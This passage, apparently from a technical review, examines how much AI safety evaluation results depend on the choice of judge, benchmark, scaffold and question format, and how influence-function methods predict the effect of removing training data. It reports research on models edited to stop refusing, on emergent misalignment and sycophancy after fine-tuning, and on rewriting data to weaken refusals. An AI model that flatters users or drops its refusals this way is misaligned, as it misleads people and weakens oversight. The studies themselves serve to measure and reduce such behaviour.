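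The 80% horizon depends even more on the specification. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. For what appears to be Opus 4.5, it gives an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but about 5 minutes on tasks chosen at random. METR's figure was 42 minutes. A statistician working with METR replied that their own similar model gave roughly twice METR's figures for recent AI models. The two models probably disagree because the reanalysis included tasks whose lengths were only estimates, which made difficulty appear to vary more.

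### Trends and longer tasks

METR's best-known claim is about how fast horizons grow, and that growth rate is less sensitive to errors in task length than the horizons themselves. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time doesn't change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation tested. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

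Changing the tasks can affect the trend more. METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lowering the estimates for older models and raising them for newer ones makes growth look faster.

Equal growth in the horizon may not mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. The more flexible fit predicted held-out results better, and it showed that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

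By May 2026, the task suite had become too easy for AI models, and METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published its revised evaluation on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The revision adds tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

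Longer tasks should bring ū closer to η, so results on very short tasks distort the horizon less. But people rarely complete long tasks under timed conditions, so the horizon depends more on estimates of human completion time as tasks get longer. In the older suite, only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had a measured human time, according to the statistician working with METR.

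## How far protocol choices move reported safety results

Derivatives help explain METR's time horizon, but finding how a new judge or scaffold changes a safety score requires rerunning the evaluation. Several 2026 studies tested enough combinations of such changes to show when their separate effects can be added together.

### Five scorers on the same responses

Khan and Hadfield-Menell paired each of five benchmarks' prompts with each benchmark's scorer, which gave 25 combinations, including the five benchmarks as released. A scorer is the judge model together with its instructions, rubric, scale and examples. All five benchmarks take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI companies, so they appear to measure the same thing. The study tested 13 open models: four standard chat models, three "abliterated" models, which had been edited to stop them refusing, and six fine-tuned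 models, some of them specialised in finance or medicine.

The scorers apply very different standards:

| Scorer | What it looks for | Average on its own prompts | Unsafe rate on ForbiddenQuestions prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| HEx-PHI | Compliance that violates policy, scored 1 to 5 | 2.5 out of 5 | 0.29 |
| HarmEval | Any ethical concern | 0.57 | 0.35 |
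| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | Some level of answer | 0.97 | 0.97 |

In the last column, the unsafe rate for a single set of responses ranges from 12% to 97% depending on the scorer. The ForbiddenQuestions judge, a small older model (ChatGLM2-6B), also flags nearly everything on the other prompt sets. Its scores barely differ between models, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of their model rankings.

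Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much each model's unsafe rate varied when only the scorer changed and when only the prompts changed. The median standard deviation was 0.155 for scorer swaps and 0.099 for prompt-set swaps. Scorer swaps caused more variation for eight of the 13 models. The evidence is weak (one-sided p = 0.05), and they call it suggestive.

The comparison also depends on which benchmarks it includes. JailbreakBench's strict scorer gave similar rates across prompt sets, with a standard deviation of 0.056, compared with 0.142 for StrongREJECT's scorer. Scorers disagreed nearly twice as much about responses to HarmEval's prompts (0.197) as about responses to StrongREJECT's (0.107). HarmEval's developers selected its prompts with a toxicity filter, while StrongREJECT's prompts ask for specific, checkable information.

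If a strict scorer lowered every model's rate equally, the ranking would stay the same. The ranking was roughly stable at the extremes, where Gemma-2 was always among the three safest models and two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe. In the middle, one finance model's rank spanned nine positions, and the ranks of another finance model and a medical model each spanned six. Someone choosing between two fine-tuned models of middling safety could therefore get opposite answers from two reputable benchmarks.

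### Three scaffolds, four benchmarks and six models

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, changed the software around the model instead. Six leading models, in their February 2026 versions, answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored responses:

- ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools, such as a calculator.
- The multi-agent scaffold adds a critic, after which the model can revise its answer once.
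- Map-reduce splits the question into sub-questions, sends each to a separate call (a "worker"), and combines the answers.

The benchmarks were BBQ, which tests for social bias; TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions; a sycophancy test, which checks whether models agree with an opinion just because the user stated it; and a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones.

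Models gave a safe response 75.9% of the time when they answered directly. Map-reduce lowered this by 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered it by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had preregistered as too small to matter. Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Without that model, the map-reduce loss is 5.6 points.

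The averages hide large effects in opposite directions. The table gives changes in percentage points, relative to direct answers to the same questions.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

The average is therefore sensitive to which benchmarks are included. Without BBQ, the multi-agent scaffold would show an average gain of about 2 points, and the map-reduce loss would shrink to less than 2 points without TruthfulQA.

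The effect of a protocol change varies as much across models as across benchmarks. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average over the five models with valid data rose by only 0.4 points.

A smaller experiment put 220 questions to five models in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended scores were 4.8 points higher on BBQ, 5.7 higher on TruthfulQA and 19.6 higher on sycophancy, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a general knowledge test that Gringras included for comparison. The experiment used a fixed rule to score the multiple-choice answers and a language model to judge the open-ended ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and scoring method. The model that resisted sycophancy most often also changed with the format, from GPT-5.2 in multiple-choice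 form (57.1%, against 42.1% for Opus 4.6) to Opus 4.6 in open-ended form (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2).

### What the specification curves left out

Gringras also ran two specification curves on the stored responses. The main curve has 18 specifications, which vary the benchmarks included, the models included and whether an unreadable answer counts as unsafe. Map-reduce significantly lowered the odds of a safe response in all 18, by 27% to 49%. An exploratory curve varies nine choices and has 384 specifications, of which 256 include map-reduce. The odds fell in 249 of those, significantly in 233.

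This support is weaker than it looks because the main curve omits the choices most likely to change the result. Some of its specifications leave out sycophancy or XSTest/OR-Bench, but none leaves out BBQ or TruthfulQA, which accounts for most of the map-reduce loss. The result for the multi-agent scaffold was much less stable. The scaffold slightly reduced safety in the main analysis, but 74.2% of the specifications in the exploratory curve showed a significant improvement.

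A specification curve also can't detect an error that all its specifications share. In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, the scoring code sometimes misread the pronoun "I" as a choice of option I. When Gringras fixed the code, the gap between two frameworks fell from 48 points to 15. The curve hadn't revealed the error, and Gringras found it by reading the raw responses.

An earlier version of the study detected refusals by keyword, and its labels agreed poorly with those of the language-model judge that replaced this method. The keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. One result for DeepSeek changed from a fall of 14.2 points to a rise of 3.6.

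### Testing whether separate effects add up

The format experiment directly tests additivity because Gringras also crossed the question format with a simple scaffold, in which three calls each answer the whole question and a fourth combines their answers. The table shows the number of safe or correct responses out of 1,100.

| | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 772 | 843 |
| Three full answers, then combined | 772 | 837 |

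The open-ended format added 71 safe or correct responses and the scaffold added none, so the predicted total for both changes is 843 if their effects add. The actual total was 837, an interaction of only half a percentage point. This is a weak test of whether the effects add, because the scaffold alone did not change the total. With open-ended questions, the scaffold also changed individual scores in ways the total doesn't show, lowering the sycophancy score from 191 to 182 out of 350 and raising a factual recall score from 37 to 39 out of 50.

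Other predictions from the same study do much worse:

| Prediction | Sum of separate effects | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions with the simple scaffold | 76.6% | 76.1% |
| Opus 4.6 on sycophancy, from map-reduce's average effect | 49.4% | 32.2% |
| Llama 4 on sycophancy, from map-reduce's average effect | 11.4% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek on open-ended BBQ, from GPT-5.2's format effect | 105.9% | 100% |
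| TruthfulQA with map-reduce, from the effect of removing the answer options | 89.2% | 64.2% |

The two sycophancy predictions fail because the scaffold's effect depends on the model. An average effect of 0.4 points does not help predict either model's score, and finding out whether a model's score rises or falls requires running that model through the scaffold.

The BBQ prediction fails because a score can't exceed 100%. Switching to open-ended questions raised GPT-5.2's score from 90.0% to 99.2%, but DeepSeek started at 96.7% and had less room to improve. Adding effects on the log-odds scale, as logistic regression does, solves this problem. The switch multiplied GPT-5.2's odds of a safe answer by about 13, and the same multiplier would take DeepSeek to 99.7%. But changing the scale can't help with Opus 4.6 and Llama 4, because their scores moved in opposite directions.

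Floor effects can similarly hide differences between models. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested models in conversations where another model, the auditor, probed for unsafe behaviour. Using GPT-5 as the auditor pushed even the safety-trained models' scores towards the bottom of the scale, and the differences between those models largely disappeared. An evaluator who saw only these scores might wrongly conclude that the models were equally safe.

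The prediction that map-reduce would raise TruthfulQA scores fails because map-reduce changed the task. Gringras traced what each call received and found signs of answer options in 75 of 150 inputs to the step that splits the question, but in only 8 of 423 inputs to the workers. The workers were in effect answering open-ended questions, which scored 5.7 points higher in the format experiment. In that experiment, however, every call saw the whole question, and a judge scored the answer in the model's own words. In map-reduce, the final call had to pick one of the listed options using answers from workers that mostly hadn't seen them.

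Gringras then gave the options back to the workers on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. This recovered 91% of the map-reduce loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none for Llama 4. The new prompts also told workers to consider the options, so having the options back may not explain all of the recovery.

### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and co-authors set out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement, handles many such choices at once. It treats each choice as a factor and divides the variance of the scores among the factors and their interactions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies it to language-model judges. If an evaluator averages scores over N items, V wordings of the judge's instructions and M judges, the main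 terms in the variance of the average are

item/N + wording/V + judge/M + (item × judge)/(NM) + (wording × judge)/(VM)

where each name stands for the variance due to that factor or interaction. Adding items does nothing to reduce the wording and judge terms, so with enough items the usual interval becomes narrow around an average that another judge would not reproduce.

Messing estimated these terms for AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, the industry consortium that paid Messing's salary. Three judges scored 141 responses from four models, using five wordings. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and the interaction between item and judge for another 16.7%. By these figures, even an unlimited number of items would reduce the standard error by only about a fifth to a quarter. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of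 each would reduce it by 49%, at nine times the cost. The judge term matters if the result is meant to hold with other judges, but an evaluator who cares only about the verdict of one fixed panel can leave it out.

Wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, whereas Zhang found that surface wording moved one model's harmful-response rate by 20 points. The interaction between wording and judge, which accounted for 12.4%, may explain much of the difference. A new wording can make one judge stricter and another more lenient, and these changes cancel out when averaged across judges, but Zhang used only one judge. The two studies also used different sets of wordings, and 94% of Messing's responses were clearly safe, which left little for the judges to disagree about.

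### Why the shares differ between studies

The AILuminate results do not show that the judge matters more than the model under test. Messing counted each pair of prompt and response as an item, so the item terms include differences between the four tested models. Gautam and colleagues varied the tested model explicitly and found that it was the largest source of variance.

| Study | Factors varied | Main results |
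|---|---|---|
| Messing, AILuminate | Responses, judge, wording | Judge 43.8%, item 20.8%, item × judge 16.7%, wording × judge 12.4% |
| Messing, MMLU | Questions, tested model, prompt; no judge | Questions 80%, question × model 10.5%, model 6.7%, prompt 2.7% |
| Gringras | Benchmark, tested model, scaffold | Benchmark 15.1%, model × benchmark 1.9%, model 1.5%, scaffold 0.5% |
| Gautam and colleagues | Tested model, auditor, judge | Tested model 0.52, auditor 0.28, judge 0.25 |

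A factor that a study holds fixed gets no share, however important it is. Gringras held the judge fixed, so the figures don't measure how much a different judge would have mattered.

The results also depend on which options a study includes. Gautam and colleagues tested both safety-trained and abliterated models, so their models differ more than a typical set of candidates would, although they report similar results within each group. When they added GPT-5 as an auditor and judge, the auditor's figure rose from 0.28 to 0.39 and the judge's fell from 0.25 to 0.18. In the MMLU study, Messing excluded a prompt that didn't ask for a letter answer and led to many cut-off responses. Including it and counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share due to prompt choice from 2.7% to 70%.

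The studies also divide different totals. Messing splits the variance of an average, in which most of the noise from individual responses has cancelled out. Gringras splits the variance of individual safe-or-unsafe labels, and 77.6% of it remains unexplained. Gautam and colleagues report partial values, which compare each factor only with the unexplained variance and so need not sum to 1. In a balanced design, their figures would correspond to about 39%, 14% and 12% of the total variance.

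Finally, a large share may be irrelevant to the conclusion. Gringras's 15.1% for the benchmark mostly means that some benchmarks are harder than others, which affects all models alike. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, show how to keep only the parts that matter for a ranking. They define the reliability of a ranking of models as

model / [model + (model × task)/tasks + (model × scaffold)/scaffolds + remainder/(tasks × scaffolds)]

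where "tasks" and "scaffolds" are the numbers used, and the other terms are variances. The separate effect of the scaffold doesn't appear, because a scaffold that helps every model equally leaves their order unchanged. The interaction between model and scaffold does appear, and adding tasks can't reduce it.

Hardy and colleagues applied this to nine benchmarks of agents' capabilities rather than their safety. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, had reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models had reliabilities between 0.15 and 0.84, and adding any number of similar tasks would have raised these by at most 0.10. The data can therefore show clearly which system did best without showing which model was responsible.

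Gringras estimated the reliability of an overall safety ranking across benchmarks and scaffolds at 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879. The estimate uses only five models and rises to 0.58 when the sycophancy test is removed. The data are therefore too limited to show whether a single combined safety score is nearly worthless or quite reliable.

Gautam and colleagues argue that most differences between capable judges are shifts in overall level, which largely cancel when an evaluator compares two models, and that differences between auditors don't cancel this way. They didn't measure how much of the judge effect cancels. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results are a reason for caution, because changing the benchmark's prompts or scorer reordered the models in the middle of their ranking.

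### When a stricter judge is measuring something else

One reply to these studies is that the judges disagree because they apply different standards, not because they make errors. HarmEval's scorer checks whether a response raises an ethical concern, while JailbreakBench's checks whether it contains specific harmful details. A response that explains in general terms how data breaches expose private information should therefore be flagged under the first standard but not the second. On this view, the spread between the two scorers reflects two different quantities rather than uncertainty about one, and their average measures neither.

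Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that the most disputed responses were often general explanations of harmful methods, reflections on hypothetical cases, or refusals that went on to explain the topic. Disagreement was also concentrated in certain categories. The average correlation between different benchmarks' rankings of the models was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. Within the same benchmark, the privacy ranking had an average correlation of 0.69 with the rankings for other harms. A model's privacy rank therefore depended more on the benchmark than on anything specific to privacy.

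Different definitions of harm don't explain all the disagreement. Zhang's sets of instructions all stated the same definition, so the gaps between their results must have another cause. A scorer that flags 97% of responses also isn't applying a useful alternative definition, because it no longer separates safe models from unsafe ones.

When two judges disagree, an evaluator can check whether they rank the responses in the same order. If they do, they differ only in their cut-off, and the evaluator can choose one that suits the purpose. If they don't, no cut-off will reconcile them. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) makes a similar distinction for models that assess danger in photographs. One model correctly rated a person standing on a railway track as being at greater risk than a person above a rail yard, but its cut-off was wrong, so it labelled both scenes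 safe.

Human labels can help settle which judge is better, but only if they capture the intended concept. On one benchmark that Barrios and Barrios examined, a rule that used only the length of the image's longest side matched 82.3% of the safety labels, so a judge could agree with most of those labels without recognising any danger.

### What to rerun and what to calculate

From stored scores, an evaluator can calculate exactly how a result would change if the benchmarks had different weights or unreadable answers counted differently. The variance formula predicts only how much the item terms would shrink if more items of the same kind were added. To measure the effect of a new judge, question format or scaffold, the evaluator must rerun every model in the comparison on every benchmark that matters. If two of these changes are made together, the evaluator must also run the combination.

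Rescoring is cheap, so a developer comparing two models has little reason to rely on a single judge. A random sample of the stored responses is often enough to show whether a second judge would change the conclusion, and a pilot that crosses a few judges with a few wordings shows where extra effort would help. In Messing's projections for AILuminate, the full design of five wordings, three judges and eight repeats cost about 120 times as much as the basic design, but was only slightly more precise than a design with three judges and three wordings.

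When new responses are needed, an auditor can start with the scaffold that users will get. Tracing what each call receives is an easy first check, since missing answer options or safety instructions would change the test. An auditor could save money by assuming that two effects add on the log-odds scale, but should first check this by running the combination on a sample of items for each model. None of these studies supports predicting how a scaffold will affect one model from how it affected another.

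Readers need to know how the evaluator produced a published score to judge whether it applies to their own case. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend publishing the judge model and its version, its instructions, rubric, scale and threshold, any examples it was given, the aggregation rule, and the alternative protocols the evaluator considered.

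## When the model would have to be retrained

Changing the test items, the judge or the scaffold does not change the trained model. A developer may also want to know how a safety score would change if certain examples had been missing from the training data. Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot (trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples) and the harmful-response rate rises. If the company suspects one batch of examples, it can retrain without that batch and rerun the evaluation. Training-data attribution methods are meant to predict the result without retraining. Most use influence scores, which are the same derivatives as in regression but computed for a model with millions or billions of parameters.

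### The formula for a trained network

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its average loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the training examples. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the classical influence function to this process. For a score φ, the predicted change from removing training example i is

(1/n) × ∇φ′ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

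Here n is the number of training examples, ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, and ∇ is the vector of derivatives with respect to every parameter. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss and measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The formula is the negative of the influence score for a general estimating equation, with A = nH. An example has more influence in directions where the loss is flat, because the other examples constrain the parameters only weakly there.

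A network with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian H with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. Koh and Liang instead compute H⁻¹∇φ once, using a method that needs only products of the Hessian and a vector, and then multiply the result by each example's gradient, ∇ℓᵢ. If the loss curves downwards in some direction, they use damping, which replaces H with H + λI to add a small number λ to the curvature in every direction.

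A harmful-response rate adds a difficulty, because each label is 0 or 1 and doesn't change smoothly with the parameters. The probability of each response does change smoothly, so φ can be the expected rate over all the responses the model might give. Its gradient is the average, over sampled responses, of

(label − mean label for that request) × ∇ log P(response)

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this with graded scores from a judge model and ten responses to each of 44 prompts. With 0-or-1 labels, a prompt adds nothing to the gradient if all ten responses get the same label. When the chance of a harmful response is 1%, that happens about 90% of the time, so safer models need many more samples. The gradient also depends on the judge, so an evaluator who switches judges has to recompute the influence scores.

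### What the formula assumes

The formula predicts the effect of retraining accurately only under conditions that large networks usually violate.

| Assumption | What happens in a neural network |
|---|---|
| The loss has one minimum | Many different parameter settings fit about equally well, and a new run may reach a different one |
| Training has reached the minimum | Developers usually stop earlier |
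| The loss curves upwards in every direction | Some directions are flat or curve downwards, so H has no inverse or the prediction has the wrong sign |
| The change is small | Removing many examples also changes the Hessian |
| The same data always give the same model | Random starting parameters and the random order of the examples change the result |

An invented example with one parameter shows how unfinished training and curvature interact. Gradient descent moves the parameter downhill in T small steps of size η. The loss has constant curvature h, and an extra example pulls on the parameter with a constant force. The final parameter then responds to that pull in proportion to

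(1 − (1 − ηh)^T) / h

If h is positive, this approaches 1/h, the value used in the influence formula, as training continues. The table compares the two values for 10,000 steps of size 0.01.

| Curvature h | Influence formula, 1/h | Actual response after 10,000 steps | Formula with damping of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 63 | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 99.5 | 99 |
| −0.005 | −200 | 130 | 200 |

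In the nearly flat direction, with a curvature of 0.0001, the undamped formula overstates the response a hundredfold because 10,000 steps are far too few to reach the minimum. Where the loss curves downwards, the undamped formula gets the sign wrong. Damping corrects the sign and makes the other predictions much more accurate, because here λ equals 1/(ηT), which roughly approximates the effect of a run of this length. The predictions depend on the amount of damping, and the data alone don't determine the right amount.

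None of these problems arises when only the evaluation changes. Dropping test items or reweighting Chatbot Arena votes leaves the network's parameters fixed, so the analyst doesn't need the network's Hessian and refits only an average or a small regression. Repeating that refit on the same labels always gives the same result. AMIP can still miss an influential set of observations because of masking, but each refit is exact and takes little compute.

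### Early tests against retraining

Koh and Liang first tested the formula on a logistic regression that classified handwritten digits. The formula's predictions closely matched the changes in loss when they removed one example at a time and retrained. They then tested it on a network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged after 500,000 steps. With damping of 0.01, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 for the 100 most influential examples. But each retraining run started from the network's already trained parameters, so the experiment didn't show how removing an example would change the loss if the network were trained from scratch.

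Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested the assumption of small changes separately in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They used logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, which has a single minimum, and removed groups of similar examples making up 0.25% to 25% of the training data. Across five datasets, with 1,700 groups in each, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects, which compares only their rank order, was 0.89 to 0.99. The predicted sizes were often badly wrong. They were usually too small because the formula, like AMIP, keeps the curvature of the full data.

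Recalculating the Hessian for the examples left after removing a group made the predictions much more accurate, but it requires a new matrix inversion for each group. Basu, You and Feizi instead added second-order terms to the prediction in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019), which improved the correlation between predicted and actual effects in linear models. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which the predicted order is wrong, so the high correlations they found depend partly on the datasets.

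In neural networks, even the order of the predicted effects became unreliable. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) began with a network trained on measurements of iris flowers, which was small enough for them to compute the Hessian exactly. With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the Spearman correlation between the predicted effects and those found by retraining was 0.97. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.51. Weight decay adds curvature to the training loss, so it affects both the retrained model and the prediction, whereas damping affects only the prediction.

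Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation between the formula's predictions and the retraining results from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also made the predictions worse. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, even retraining gave a noisy measurement of one example's effect. A low correlation there may therefore come partly from noise in the retraining results as well as from errors in the formula.

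According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, Bae and co-authors showed in 2022 that influence functions in neural networks approximate the "proximal Bregman response function" rather than the effect of retraining. This function describes what happens if training continues from the existing parameters with a different weight on one example, while penalties discourage changes to the parameters and to the model's predictions on the training data. An influence score that accurately predicts how the current model would respond to a little more training on an example may therefore be a poor guide to how a new model trained without that example would behave. A company deciding whether to leave a batch out of its next training run needs to predict the new model's behaviour.

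### Better curvature, or the whole training run

Researchers now commonly compare attribution methods using the linear datamodeling score. They retrain the model on many random subsets of the training data and calculate the Spearman correlation between the results predicted by the attribution method and the actual results. For example, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) reuses the results of 100 training runs of GPT-2, a small language model, each on half of the training text.

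Several methods approximate the Hessian so that the formula can be computed for large models. K-FAC treats each layer separately and replaces that layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces about 280 trillion numbers to about 34 million. EK-FAC improves the approximation by correcting K-FAC's estimates of curvature, which requires another pass through the training data. In 2023, Grosse and co-authors used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. TRAK, which Park and co-authors introduced the same year, compresses each example's gradient with a random projection and can average the results over several trained models.

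These methods make the calculation possible, but they still rely on the assumptions about training. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead calculates how the score depends on the actual training run. A run is a chain of updates, each of which uses a small batch of examples to change the parameters. MAGIC works backwards through the chain, from the final score to the first update, and adds up each example's effect at every step that used it. This gives the exact derivative even if training stopped early or the loss has many minima. In the one-parameter example, it would give the actual response after 10,000 steps instead of 1/h.

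Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets containing 1% of the training examples, retrained, and compared the actual losses on test examples with the predictions.

| Model and training data | Correlation for MAGIC | Correlation for TRAK and EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, small photographs | 0.96 | About 0.25 |
| Gemma-2B, instructions and answers | 0.97 | No better than chance |

MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes almost exactly, while the predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were the wrong order of magnitude. Like other linear predictions, MAGIC's became less accurate for larger changes to the data, such as removing 20% of the examples.

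These correlations come from a favourable case. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the starting parameters and the order of the data, so the runs differed only in which examples were missing. If a developer retrains with a new random order, the new order also changes the model, and no attribution method can predict that part of the change. Averaging MAGIC's predictions over several runs can estimate the average effect, but it takes more compute. The removed sets were also random, whereas a data-dropping check searches for the most extreme set, which moves the model further and may make the linear prediction less accurate.

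MAGIC takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model once, for each quantity to be predicted. An average over a whole benchmark counts as one quantity, so the computation needn't grow with the number of test items. But a developer who wants to know the effect of removing one particular batch can retrain without it, which takes less computation. MAGIC saves computation only when there are many candidate batches or the developer wants to search for the most influential one. For a single quantity on the small-photograph data, TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC, but their running time hardly grows as more quantities are added.

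MAGIC also needs a training process that responds smoothly to small changes in the weights, and many standard processes don't. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't measure the influence of examples used before that point.

Influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of dropping data in models that have about as many parameters as training examples, or more. In least squares with as many coefficients as observations, for example, every leverage is 1, so the influence score misses the entire effect of dropping an observation. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) rescales the influence of each example to correct for this. The correction adds little computation and made predictions significantly more accurate on a range of real datasets. It accounts for the change in curvature,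 but not for unfinished training or differences between runs.

### Safety behaviour after retraining

Researchers have recently begun to test attribution methods on safety behaviour by removing the examples a method selects and retraining the model. Paulo and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad advice about one subject starts giving harmful answers about others. They fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. A judge model scored the fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated questions from 0 to 9, and answers scoring below 3 counted as misaligned. The researchers repeated each filtering experiment 12 times, with different starting parameters and data orders.

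| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 examples | About 45% |
| Without a random 20% | About 45% |
| Without the most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Without the least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

The influence scores correctly predicted which removals would lower the rate and which would raise it. They also contained information beyond how harmful an example looked, since removing the 20% of examples that WildGuard, a safety classifier, rated most harmful did not significantly change the rate. Paulo and colleagues then divided the examples into tenths by influence and trained on each tenth alone. The rate was about 20 percentage points higher with the most influential tenth than with a random tenth, and about 20 points lower with the least influential.

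The scores transferred poorly between models. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's training data using scores from Qwen or Llama models, the gap between removing the most and least influential examples was usually smaller. For two of the three kinds of advice, some pairs of models had negatively correlated scores. A developer can't assume that scores from a small model will identify the most influential examples for a larger one.

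Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, found similar effects in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned the models on mixtures of harmless and misaligned examples. Removing the most influential examples before retraining substantially reduced how "evil" or sycophantic the models were. Their method replaces the gradient of the model's loss on a particular answer with the gradient of an internal signal that tracks the trait. It worked better than ordinary influence functions and used about the same amount of compute.

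Simpler methods sometimes worked as well. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by people. This raised the model's "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100, and its score for following instructions from 38 to 67. They then used the internal signal, which requires no gradients, to select the 5% of conversations that looked safest. A model fine-tuned on only those conversations had an "evil" score of 0.8 and still scored 67 for following instructions. This filter took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions. Scoring a billion documents with influence functions would take about 37 years on the same hardware, not including the time needed to approximate the Hessian.

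Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, got much less encouraging results. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and studied abstention, or declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. For each model, they selected the 2.5% of examples with the highest or lowest influence scores, then deleted them or doubled their weight and retrained. Neither change reliably moved abstention in the predicted direction, and other weights didn't help.

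They repeated the experiment for safety refusals in OLMo2-7B. The table shows the results on HarmBench, where a higher score means a safer model.

| Change to the selected examples | Predicted effect | HarmBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 84.1% |
| Delete those predicted to weaken refusal | Rise | 82.5% |
| Delete those predicted to strengthen refusal | Fall | 82.5% |
| Delete random examples | | 80.6% |
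| Double the weight of those predicted to strengthen refusal | Rise | 81.6% |
| Double the weight of those predicted to weaken refusal | Fall | 86.3% |

Three of the four predictions had the wrong sign. But the changes were about 2 percentage points, roughly one standard error for a test with a few hundred requests, so they suggest no visible effect more than a reversed one. Deleting random examples changed the score more than deleting either selected group did.

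Deleting the examples predicted to strengthen refusal had little effect, but when Luo and colleagues replaced the answers in those examples with answers that discouraged refusal, the HarmBench score fell to 41.6%. Doing the same to random examples lowered it only to 63.1%. The influence scores had therefore found examples that could strongly affect the behaviour. This doesn't validate the predicted effect of deletion, because rewriting is a different change from the one the formula describes.

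*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (Lee, Rosser and colleagues, 2026) also found that filtering fine-tuning data often failed to remove broad behaviours. The paper tested several ways of selecting examples to remove, including having a language model read each document. Removing the selected examples often worked less well than removing random ones.

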